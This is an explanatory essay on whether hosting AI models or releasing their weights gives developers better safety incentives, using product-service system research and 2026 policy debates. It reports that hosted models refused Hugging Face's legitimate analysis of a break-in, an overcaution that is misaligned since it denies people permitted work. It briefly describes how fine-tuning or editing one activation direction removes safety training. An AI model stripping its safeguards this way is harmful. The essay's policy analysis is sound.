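# AI as a hosted service or as released weights: how the choice changes developers' safety incentives

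## What the developer keeps and gives up under each arrangement

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access through an app or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model), as Anthropic does with Claude. Or it can publish the model for anyone to download and run, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. The choice affects price, privacy and competition. It also determines what the developer can still do if something goes wrong after launch, so it may change how hard the developer tries to prevent problems. Which arrangement gives a developer better reasons to make a model safe and keep it safe for as long as people use it?

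The two arrangements differ in whether the developer shares the model's weights, a file of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Copying the file costs almost nothing, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

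Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers the provider controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers don't release the training data or training code.

### After launch

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, a developer can update its safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the system down, but afterward it can do none of these things to the copies that other people hold.

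Suppose someone finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals a month after launch and posts it online. A hosting provider can search its logs for the wording, add a filter that catches it, and retrain the model to refuse. Everyone then gets the repaired version, because the provider controls which version is running. The provider can also slow down or block particular accounts, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) identifies as an advantage of APIs.

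A provider that hosts its model sees the requests and answers but little of what people then do with the answers, and people probe and bypass hosted safeguards too. As Solaiman and colleagues note, a model behind an API can also change without notice, so software that a customer built and tested last month may now behave differently.

With open weights, the developer can respond to the same trick by publishing a repaired version and a warning, but it can't make anyone install the repair. It can also ask sites that distribute the weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, to remove the old version. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant barrier to casual misusers. A determined user can still get the old version if somebody has stored a copy or posted one elsewhere.

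*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what a developer keeps after releasing weights. It is a joint work of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights itself and so has little reason to exaggerate what a developer loses by doing so. The framework covers methods for tracing altered copies to their source, such as watermarks in the weights, which a determined person can defeat. A developer can also watch public copies and look for signs of misuse on comparable hosted models.

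Once a developer releases a model's weights, it relies largely on the safety training already in them to prevent misuse. A few steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can often remove that training, and fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken it even when the user intends no harm. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but can't take them back afterward.

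### Options in between

Developers can keep some control while giving more people access, for example by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, did this with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could have stopped at any stage before the last. Staging can also be very short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after first offering it as a hosted model.

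A developer can also restrict downloads to approved users. This prevents most other people from getting the weights, but the developer has no technical means of retrieving the copies that approved users hold.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers alter a model without holding its weights. The customer supplies training examples, and the provider trains a variant and runs it on its own servers. The provider can still monitor the variant and withdraw it. But Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's safeguards, so keeping the weights private doesn't by itself prevent changes to the model's behaviour.

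Large models need expensive hardware, so many users reach open weights through a company that runs them for a fee. Solaiman and colleagues put the basic hardware for running DeepSeek v3 at $256,000 or more, before the cost of servers, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. To the user, this looks the same as using a model hosted by its developer. But the company that can watch for abuse and ban accounts may have had no part in training the model, and the company that trained it can't see how the host's customers use it. A user banned by one host can also go to another, or rent machines and run the model alone.

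| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can watch use and ban accounts | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Developer | Developer | Yes, including customers' variants |
| Download for approved users | Developer and approved users | Each holder, for its own copy | Only if the recipients cooperate |
| Open weights served by another company | Anyone who downloads them | The serving company, for its own customers | No |
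| Open weights on the user's own machines | Anyone who downloads them | Only the user | No |

### Selling the use of a thing

Companies were choosing between selling a product and selling its use long before AI. Researchers in business and industrial ecology call the second kind of offer a product-service system. The supplier sells use or results, and often keeps ownership of the product. *Eight types of product–service system* (Tukker, 2004) distinguished at least eight varieties, which researchers now sort into three classes.

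In a product-oriented system, the customer buys the product and the supplier adds a service, as when a shop sells a washing machine with a maintenance contract. In a use-oriented system, the provider owns the product and customers pay to use it, as in car sharing. In a result-oriented system, the customer pays for an agreed result. With office copiers, for example, the maker installs the machine, keeps owning it, and charges for each print.

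Tukker explains in *Product-Service Systems* why this might change a supplier's behaviour. A firm that sells washing machines earns more when the old ones wear out, whereas one that charges for washing has to pay for every breakdown, so it wants sturdy machines that are easy to repair. The copier makers also monitor their machines remotely and replace one when it shows signs of failing, much as a hosting provider can do with a model.

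Faludi, Bakker and Balkenende (2025) observe in *Business Models* that software can sit anywhere on this scale. A monthly chatbot subscription resembles a rental. An API billed by the amount of text it processes is result-oriented, like the copier billed by the print. Open weights are at the opposite end because they are a pure product, which the developer often gives away. If the developer also sells support, the offer becomes product-oriented.

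But the comparison to a copier is imperfect in ways that matter for incentives. A broken copier makes no prints, so it earns no money. The developer of a hosted model is paid for output more than for results, so it earns as much from a false or dangerous answer as from a good one, at least until the customer notices and leaves.

Weights also don't wear out; they are the same numbers after a billion requests. The argument for product-service systems therefore applies less directly, because it relies on the provider paying to repair or replace flimsy products. A model's safeguards do become less effective over time, as people discover new tricks and new harmful uses. Updating the safeguards costs money, but the provider doesn't have to spend it to keep the model running.

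Finally, copying weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who downloads a model can supply it to the whole world, unlike someone who buys a washing machine. Commey makes a similar contrast with cheap drones, which spread a capability widely but still need factories and operators. A careless open-weight release can therefore do far more damage than the careless sale of one appliance, and the developer can't buy the copies back.

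Advocates of the original idea mostly hoped to save materials and energy, and the evidence is thin even for those savings. *Sustainability potential of Nordic PSS models*, part of a report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, describes early hopes of cutting environmental impact by up to 90 per cent and finds that the benefits have yet to be demonstrated.

### Who bears the harm

Stahel (1994), in *The Utilization-Focused Service Economy*, described an ordinary sale as a "point-of-no-return in the transfer of liability". In his scheme, the producer then carries only the risk of a six- or twelve-month warranty, and the buyer carries all other risks. A producer that sells only the use of its machines, such as copiers or washing machines, carries all the risks for as long as the machines exist.

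Lifecycle responsibility is a supplier's continuing duty for, or financial stake in, what its product does from delivery until it is retired. Governments can impose it by law. *Leasing* (Fishbein, McGarry and Dillon, 2000) describes rules that make manufacturers take back discarded goods and pay for recycling them.

Hosted access gives a developer the means to look after a model throughout its life, but the contract can remove much of the developer's financial stake in doing so. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering (2026)*, a study of the terms of service of AI coding tools, quotes Anthropic's terms as capping its total liability at the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. Replit, which runs an online coding service, requires users to cover any loss it suffers through their use of the service. So Stahel's producer, who carries all the risks, doesn't describe these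 hosts very well.

Terms like these can lead to moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of any loss and cannot fully observe the behaviour. A customer can't easily check how closely a provider monitors for abuse or how thoroughly it tested its latest update. Moral hazard also affects users. People tend to treat a shared car with less respect than their own, and Faludi and colleagues note that bicycle-sharing companies build their bicycles to survive rough use.

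It matters a great deal whether the harm falls on customers, meaning those who pay for a model or use it, or on people who have no dealings with the developer. Hugging Face was harmed as a customer in July 2026, when it tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse a break-in to its own systems. According to Commey, the models refused because their safeguards treated the records of the attack as offensive material. The company finished the job with an open-weight model on its own machines. As an example of harm to outsiders, Solaiman and colleagues cite apps built on image-generating models that people have used to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images of minors.

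A dissatisfied customer can complain, cancel or switch to a competitor, so a provider that wants the revenue has a reason to listen. A person depicted in a fake image made with the model doesn't have that leverage if they aren't a customer. Customers' and outsiders' interests can also conflict, since a filter strict enough to stop an attacker may also block a customer who is repairing the damage from an attack. An arrangement that makes a developer attentive to its customers could therefore leave outsiders no better off, or worse off.

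Comparing the harm done by the products of firms that chose different arrangements can overstate the effect of the arrangement. A firm that already builds reliable products is more willing to sign a contract that charges it for failures, so its better record may be due to care it took before signing. This problem, called selection, also applies to AI, because developers that host their models and developers that publish weights may also differ in money, in the capability of their models and in the laws that apply to them.

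There are three main positions on which arrangement gives developers better safety incentives. The first is that hosting does, because a developer that still runs a model loses customers and money when the model fails, and can fix it. The second is that open weights give incentives at least as good, because a developer that can't take a release back has reason to test it harder beforehand, and outsiders with the weights can check the developer's claims. The third is that the method of delivery matters less than who has to pay for harm, since a developer can profit from either arrangement while the harm falls on people it never has to compensate.

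## The case that hosting gives developers better reasons to be careful

After launch, a company that hosts its model continues to collect fees, pay for the computers and see the requests, and it can change the model at any time. The case for hosting is that all four encourage the company to take care, and that a developer of open weights has only a weaker version of each.

Writers on product-service systems worked out this reasoning for machines, chemicals and cars. Orsdemir, Deshpande and Parlakturk (2018), in *Is Servicization a Win-Win Strategy?*, credit Toffel (2002) with the point that manufacturers who bear a product's operating costs have reason to design it to last. A 1999 report by White and colleagues for the US Environmental Protection Agency describes manufacturers that had begun to treat their products as a means of delivering a service, and a later report for the same agency,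 *“Green Servicizing” for a More Sustainable US Economy* (Stoughton, Frantz and colleagues, 2009), builds on it. Mont (2002), in *Clarifying the Concept of Product-Service System*, saw potential to reduce the environmental impact of both production and consumption, but listed the environmental effects among three main uncertainties. These writers had physical goods in mind, so it's worth checking each step of the reasoning against how AI companies earn and spend money.

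### Revenue and running costs

A manufacturer that sells a machine is paid on delivery. Fishbein and colleagues note in their report on leasing that such a firm profits by selling more units, so its designers have little incentive to consider environmental effects. Bellos and Ferguson (2015) explain in *Moving from a Product-Based Economy to a Service-Based Economy* that services, by contrast, can bring in stable, recurring revenue.

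Most of what a new customer will pay an AI host arrives in later months, and only if the customer stays. If the model starts giving wrong answers about tax law, some customers will leave and the host will lose those payments. So the host has a reason to prevent and fix failures that customers notice. That reason is weaker when customers don't notice a failure or can't easily leave. Bellos and Ferguson count longer contracts among the advantages of services for manufacturers, but a customer who has signed for three years can't do much about a failure in the first year.

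An open-weight developer that gives its model away loses no payments when a copy fails. A failure can still damage its reputation, which helps it recruit staff, raise money and attract users to its next model. If it also sells hosted access to the same model, as Moonshot and Z.AI do, a flaw threatens that income. But its customers can move to another company running the same weights, so it probably collects only part of the income the model generates, and any repair it publishes also helps its competitors.

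Such a developer could also sell support. Trellis' *Servicizing*, a summary of the report by White and colleagues, describes longer responsibility as more likely to come from warranties and maintenance agreements than from replacing products with services altogether. A company that runs downloaded weights might well pay for such an agreement, though it could also hire someone else to do the work.

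The host's costs matter as well as its revenue, because it pays for the computing power behind every answer and for support staff and engineers when something goes wrong. In *New Design Challenges to Widely Implement ‘Sustainable Product-Service Systems’*, Vezzoli, Ceschin and colleagues add a saving to the ones Tukker described: a provider that keeps its machines in use for longer postpones the cost of disposing of them and making new ones. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a long-lasting machine is a model that needs few emergency repairs. If a flaw is cheaper to remove during training than after launch, a company that expects to pay for the later repair has a reason to look for it early.

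This part of the argument is weaker for safety than for machinery, because a host can save money by cutting safeguards. Filtering every request uses computing power, and reviewing suspicious accounts takes paid staff.

Charging for use doesn't guarantee even a gain in efficiency. In *The Potential of Servicizing as a Green Business Model*, Agrawal and Bellos (2015) modeled a firm that can sell a product, charge for its use, or do both. They found that a firm that charges for use offers more efficient products than a pure seller when many customers share the same machines, but less efficient ones when each customer needs a dedicated machine. They treat cloud computing as a case of heavy sharing, and hosted AI works similarly, so their result suggests that a host will try hard to make each answer cheaper, but not that the answers will be safer.

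A developer that only releases weights pays none of these running costs. Whoever runs a copy pays for the computing power and any filters, and can leave the filters out.

### Seeing problems and acting on them

Bellos and Ferguson point out that manufacturers who offer services get more accurate feedback on how their products perform in the field, and can use it to improve the design. A host that logs requests can do the same. This information makes it easier to be careful, though it isn't a motive in itself. An engineer who can look up ten thousand real conversations in which the model failed doesn't have to guess which failures are common. The logs also make it harder for the company to tell an angry customer that it didn't know about a problem.

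Customers may dislike this kind of monitoring. Vezzoli and colleagues cite Mont's observation that some product-service systems require the provider to monitor equipment at the customer's site, which gives the provider information about the customer's activities and can raise privacy concerns. A law firm might choose open weights for this reason.

The open-weight developer may learn a great deal from bug reports, published research on its model, and its own hosted version if it runs one. But outside its own service it depends on what people choose to make public, and someone using a private copy to write fraudulent emails won't disclose it.

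Finding a flaw is also worth more to a company that can fix it. A host's repair reaches every customer, so the money it spends finding flaws protects all its revenue from that model. Bellos and Ferguson make a similar point about physical products, which manufacturers can typically maintain more productively than customers can.

An open-weight developer can't make anyone install a repair, and every copy that nobody updates gives it less reason to pay for one.

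### An example with invented figures

Suppose that a month after launch, someone finds that a model often gives wrong doses when people ask about a common medicine. Repairing the flaw would cost $2 million (all figures here are invented). If the model is hosted, leaving the flaw in place would lose the company customers worth $5 million in profit. The company is $3 million better off making the repair, so it does, and every customer gets the corrected model.

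Now suppose the developer released the weights and earns nothing when people run them. A repair would still cost $2 million, but its only benefit would be a better reputation, worth $1 million. Making the repair would leave the developer $1 million worse off, so a developer that considered only money would leave the flaw alone. If it did publish a repair and users updated 60% of copies, the other 40% would still have the flaw.

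The repair could still be well worth making. Say the flaw would cost users $10 million in total, spread evenly across the copies. Updating 60% of them would save users $6 million for $2 million of work. The developer has no financial reason to do that work, because almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

The host's decision depends heavily on the $5 million figure. If the errors were subtle and the customers who noticed and left were worth only $1.5 million, the host would lose money on the repair and would have no more financial reason to make it than the open-weight developer has. The figure also excludes any harm to people who aren't customers.

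### The argument from control

Some arguments for hosting don't depend on incentives. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should let people use a model without giving them the information they would need to alter or rebuild it, and compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits, for example by retraining the model to do something its developer deliberately left out. A developer that publishes weights and training code can build in controls on use, but users can remove them.

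Shevlane also concluded that publishing part of a system and holding back the dangerous part rarely works. A user who knows enough to put the technology to good use also knows enough to misuse it. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either couldn't get any text out of it or found substitute code online and had the whole system.

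Hosting its GPT-3 models gave OpenAI much finer control over their use than releasing the weights would have. The company considered some uses generally safe, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could enforce these rules and change them later.

A host may be able to do all this without wanting to. Shevlane acknowledged the worry that developers may not make the right decisions about access, especially if they have a commercial interest in selling AI services. The proposed remedy is for governments or independent bodies to set standards for access, much as governments ban shops from selling alcohol to minors. Someone who trusted revenue to keep hosts careful would see less need for such standards.

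Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also based his argument on control when he set out the company's position in July 2026. He was responding to a letter, which Anthropic didn't sign, urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

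In the statement, published on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that more capable ones may be riskier than closed models, because it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. But he thought that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce this risk, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

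Amodei asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said that testing should determine whether open models are riskier. He also disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells hosted access, which competes with free weights, and it would gain if customers or officials came to see open models as dangerous. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this had never been his goal. Commercial interest doesn't fully predict a company's position, though. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they too depend on selling access to closed models.

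The claim that nobody can withdraw released weights comes from Anthropic, but Z.AI, which publishes weights, also accepts it in a framework it co-wrote. Amodei's statement supports the view that hosts have more control, but he doesn't argue in it that revenue from hosting makes a company more careful. The statement also leaves open how well hosts use their control.

### What a subscription pays for

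Selling the use of a product has often brought smaller environmental gains than its advocates hoped. In 2004, Tukker reviewed eight types of product-service system, judging their environmental potential partly by whether they gave providers and users built-in incentives to behave sustainably. He concluded that most types would bring marginal improvements at best. The exception was a result-oriented type he called functional results, in which the supplier promises an outcome and is free to choose how to produce it. Stoughton and colleagues, drawing on extensive, mostly European research, found improvements ranging from marginal to radical. The radical ones generally came from firms that sold a function, though two versions of the same business model could perform very differently.

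Tukker's finding is a better reason to doubt that AI hosts will protect outsiders than to doubt that they will look after their customers. Environmental damage largely harms people who are not party to the sale, and Vezzoli and colleagues observe that market prices leave out such costs. A firm that charges for washing saves money when its machines last longer, but it saves nothing by polluting less unless somebody makes it pay for pollution. Its machines could therefore become much more reliable while the environment gained very little.

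The comparison is also loose. Stoughton and colleagues cite Tukker and co-authors' caution that the usual classification fits software poorly because it assumes products are material.

With that caution in mind, a monthly AI subscription is a kind of rental, one of the types from which Tukker expected little. An API billed by the amount of text isn't a functional result either, because the host promises nothing about what the text achieves.

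A host's financial incentive to stop abuse depends on how it charges. Under a flat fee, each extra request costs the host money and brings in nothing, so it has a financial reason to stop a spammer who sends a million requests, even if it doesn't care about spam. On a metered API, the host makes money from the same spammer, at least until somebody complains. Flat fees also encourage heavier use. In Agrawal and Bellos's model, customers who pay per unit always use the product less than they would after paying a fixed price.

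The AI equivalent of a functional result would be a contract that pays for each customer complaint the model resolves, or for each program that passes agreed tests, and pays nothing for failed attempts. That would tie the developer's income much more closely to quality. But Tukker warned in the review that functional results raise unsolved problems of liability and of the risk premium, the extra amount a supplier charges for taking on risk. A later chapter by Tukker gives the example of a European maker of industrial motors that offered to install a motor, pay the electricity bill and charge by the hour of use. The company lost money on the contract when electricity prices rose.

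An AI developer that earned money only for results would face similar risks. A customer's muddled records could make a good model fail, so the developer would have to charge more or promise less. The customer would also pay only for the results named in the contract, and a program can pass every agreed test and still have a security hole.

Most hosts don't sell on those terms, so many of their safeguards depend on choices that the subscription itself doesn't encourage. Stoughton and colleagues draw the same distinction for car sharing. A company may decide to offer only low-emission cars, and that may do a lot of good, but nothing in the car-sharing model leads it to do so.

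## The case that releasing weights gives incentives at least as good

One argument that open-weight developers might be just as careful as hosts is that a host can repair a model after launch, so it has less reason to wait until the model is ready. Supporters of open weights also argue that outsiders can examine the weights and expose poor safety work, that a host can do less to customers who are able to leave, and that organisations running their own copy have more reason to use it carefully.

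### Who supports open weights, and why

The best-known statement of the case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter that Dario Amodei answered in July 2026. Nvidia's copy (2026) lists 25 original signatories, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's copy by August 3. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X.

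Many signatories would gain if open weights spread. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them, Hugging Face distributes them, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for running them. Four days after the letter, Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had largely co-opted the discussion.

Other supporters are individuals. Ben Brooks wrote *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He is a fellow at Harvard and previously led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Nathan Lambert builds open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, which also signed the letter.

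Much of the case for releasing weights isn't about developers' incentives. The letter's signatories want cheaper AI, more competition and American leadership, and they think defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) warns that an American retreat would leave other countries with Chinese models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

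In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert grouped supporters' reasons for openness under capitalism, scientific progress, concentration of power and freedom. These reasons could all hold even if open-weight developers did careless work. People can also see the benefits of openness without wanting every model released. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, at least not initially.

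### A release that nobody can undo

Because a developer can't recall published weights, it has a reason to look for the worst problems beforehand.

Releasing weights can give a developer more reason to test a model than hosting does, if the developer has to pay for all the damage the model causes. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 2% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, and that $2 million of testing would halve that chance. If a hosted model has the ability, people do $100 million of damage with it before the developer notices and switches the model off. If the weights have been released, the damage reaches $1 billion. Testing therefore prevents $1 million of expected damage under hosting and $10 million under release, so the developer would run the tests before releasing weights but not before hosting.

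Now suppose the developer expects to pay for only 5% of the damage. Testing before a release would save it $500,000 and cost $2 million, so it would skip the tests. With these figures, testing is worth the money only if the developer expects to pay for at least a fifth of the damage.

Irreversibility can make a developer test more carefully and still leave the public worse off. After the tests, the released model still carries $10 million of expected damage, five times as much as the untested hosted model.

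Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the kind of testing we would expect if this argument is right. The company, which publishes weights, gave four outside organisations early access to its model Inkling. Because users can remove a model's safety training, the company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to obey harmful requests and measured how much those versions could help with weapons and cyberattacks. A host that doesn't let customers fine-tune its model has less need to test fine-tuned versions.

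Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. This is a weaker standard than being safe, and it gets weaker whenever a less careful developer releases a more dangerous model. The company accepts that matching existing models isn't sufficient, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

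Because a release can't be undone, developers also have a reason to work on protections that still work after users download the weights. Thinking Machines is interested in removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, so that the model knows less of it even if a user removes the refusals. Early results are promising, though a capable model might infer the missing facts. But Anthropic has worked on the same method while keeping its weights private, so developers can take an interest in it without releasing weights.

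Some developers respond to the risk by withholding their best models. Brooks noted in 2025 that OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, and that Meta delayed its largest open model, citing safety concerns. It's hard to know how much safety influenced these decisions, since keeping the best model private also protects the income from selling it. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) considers the leaders of open labs sincere but suggests they would release less if that paid better.

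*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found significant disparities in safety practices across developers and jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model. If irreversibility were enough to make developers careful, one would expect most open-weight developers to be careful. Much of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as money, reputation, local law or the beliefs of the people in charge.

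Legal liability could make developers expect to pay, but Brooks objects to state laws that would hold them liable for what other people do with a modified model. He argues that such laws favour closed developers, which control how people use their models, and leave open developers with no clear way to comply. His complaint may be fair, but dropping this liability would remove one of the main reasons for a developer to worry about an irreversible release. If necessary, Brooks would instead accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release and document their decision. That would produce the testing without relying on the developer's financial incentives.

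### What outsiders can find

The letter's signatories say closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many researchers can examine open ones, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Brooks adds that auditors and regulators who have the weights can look for concealed faults, such as a tendency to write code with hidden security holes.

This affects incentives only if somebody finds the fault and publishes it, and the developer loses something as a result. A developer that expects this to happen has a reason to do the safety work properly, or at least not to exaggerate it.

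Research on refusals is the best evidence that inspection works. Thinking Machines credits open weights for the discovery that safety training is shallow. Researchers found that they could remove a model's refusals by altering a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. They could not have learned this just by sending questions to a hosted model. But the weakness was in a standard method, so the findings didn't show that any particular developer had done poor work.

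Supporters often compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. Programmers can read Linux line by line, but nobody can read the trillions of numbers in a model that way. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, argues that science needs truly open-source models, with training data and code as well as weights. Someone misusing a model also has good reason not to install a repair, unlike a Linux user offered a security fix.

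Inspection also costs money. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 essay in Interconnects, Lambert roughly estimated that running a model with 8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) would take about 100 specialised chips and cost about $10,000 a day. The largest open models have under 3 trillion parameters. Lambert argued that few attackers could afford to run such a model, but many independent inspectors couldn't afford it either. One well-funded team can help the others by publishing what it finds, though this also helps attackers if the finding is a way around the safeguards.

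A host can get some of the same scrutiny by giving selected researchers access to its weights, as Thinking Machines recommends for models it isn't ready to release. But the host chooses the researchers and can set conditions on what they publish. The strongest part of the inspection argument is that researchers can study open weights without needing the developer's goodwill.

### Customers who can leave

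A customer who builds a business on a hosted model depends on the host's prices and decisions. With open weights, the customer can keep running the same version whatever the developer does, or pay another company to run it. The letter's signatories say this gives customers greater control, and that customers don't want to get locked into a single provider.

Hosts sometimes make changes that customers dislike. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic switched two models off worldwide because it couldn't practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared service. A company with downloaded weights would still have had a working model. The same month, Willison's weblog (2026) carried a complaint that Anthropic used its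 top model for frontier AI research while saying it would sabotage others who tried.

Customers are already moving to open-weight models, mostly to save money. The chief executive of the software company Kong told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that use of open weights had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks. Switching from closed models is more difficult for the hardest tasks. According to *Media Monitor*, the top eight models on one leading ranking in October 2026 were all closed, though open ones trailed by only a few months.

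Some licences also limit companies' freedom to host a model independently of its developer. Lambert's lecture lists open-weight models, including Kimi K3, whose developers require companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once they pass $20 million. These terms give the developer continuing income from other companies' hosting, and therefore some of the incentive a host has to maintain the model. Lambert notes that courts haven't tested many of these conditions.

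The threat of customers leaving mainly puts pressure on hosts. If DeepSeek publishes a good model, OpenAI has to treat its customers better, but DeepSeek doesn't gain a reason to test its weights more carefully. So this is an argument that everyone gains from having some open models around, but it doesn't show that releasing weights makes the developer releasing them more careful.

The pressure on hosts also comes only from people who use models, and it can harm people who don't use them. A host that fears losing customers has reason to loosen a filter that blocks legitimate work, as happened to Hugging Face, but it also has reason to loosen a filter that stops fraud.

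### Organisations that run their own copy

Brooks argues that the organisations deploying a model understand what it has to do in their setting better than researchers at large technology companies do. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can test it on the kinds of case the hospital sees and retrain it where it does badly. The hospital also has good reason to be careful, because if the model gives a doctor dangerous advice, the hospital has to deal with the patient, the regulator and possibly a lawsuit, and it can't blame a host's overnight update.

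That point is about users' incentives, and it could even weaken the developer's, because a developer that expects hospitals to do their own checks may do fewer itself. Brooks replies that managing risk is a shared task in any case. Developers can clean the training data, the companies that build applications can filter requests, and banks and social media platforms can block the resulting fraud or abuse. But if each assumes that another will catch a problem, it may be missed.

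The reasoning fails completely for people who use a model to hurt others, because the victim bears the loss. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who make sexual images of children choose open models. Open weights give them the same privacy that attracts hospitals, because they can run the models offline on their own devices, where there is little chance of anyone moderating or detecting what they make.

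Nvidia defended open weights by telling Axios in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that misuse risks are "not unique to open systems". Saxe (2026) also defends them in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that cyber defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. But Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. If so, a developer that releases weights has more misuse to worry about than one that hosts its model, and fewer ways to respond.

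Another reply is that open models arrive late enough for others to prepare. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. Lambert called such a delay a blessing and argued that even an accidental open release of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed security experts in April, would have left the world more or less fine. In October, after a wave of newly disclosed software flaws, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous. The delay may well reduce the damage from a release, but it doesn't give the developer any more reason to prevent that damage. Part of the benefit comes from testing and repairs that hosts and their partners have already paid for.

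Hedlin's proposal would directly give developers the missing incentive to make open-weight models safe. The US government would budget tens of billions of dollars and promise to pay American developers for open-weight models that met set standards for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, so a developer whose model failed the safety standard would lose the payment. The incentive would cover only faults that the tests could find before release.

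## The case that who pays for harm matters more than how the model is delivered

Hedlin's plan would reward developers for safe models. A government could also make developers pay for the damage their models cause, whether they host the models or release the weights. On this view, who pays for harm matters more than how the model is delivered.

### The developer's payoff

Commey writes a private developer's payoff from a release policy as a short formula:

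payoff = π − χJ

Here π is the developer's profit under that policy, and J is the total expected harm, with later harm counting for less. At Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35 a year, harm a year away counts for about 70% of the same harm now, and harm two years away for about half. The variable χ (chi) is the fraction of the harm that the developer pays for, from 0 to 1, for example through court awards, fines or higher insurance premiums.

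A developer with a χ of 0 picks whichever policy earns the most, while one with a χ of 1 gives a dollar of damage to a stranger the same weight as a dollar of its own losses. Real developers presumably fall somewhere in between, but nobody has measured where.

Commey also describes what a planner acting for society would maximise. The planner counts everyone's benefits from a model, including privacy and competition, and subtracts a one-time loss for releases that nobody can undo. The developer's payoff omits that loss and includes the benefits only where they bring in profit. So even a developer that paid for all of J could choose differently from the planner.

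### Restricting too much and releasing too freely

The gap between the two can lead to opposite mistakes, which Commey describes in words but doesn't model.

A host may restrict its model more than is good for society. Hosting protects subscription revenue, keeps users dependent and gives the company data on how people use the model. The company gets these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, and it loses nothing when people it turned away can't defend themselves.

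A developer may also release weights too freely. A free model can attract users, become a technical standard or undercut a rival that charges for something similar. If the people harmed by misuse can't make the developer pay, the developer can come out ahead even when the harm is many times larger than its gains.

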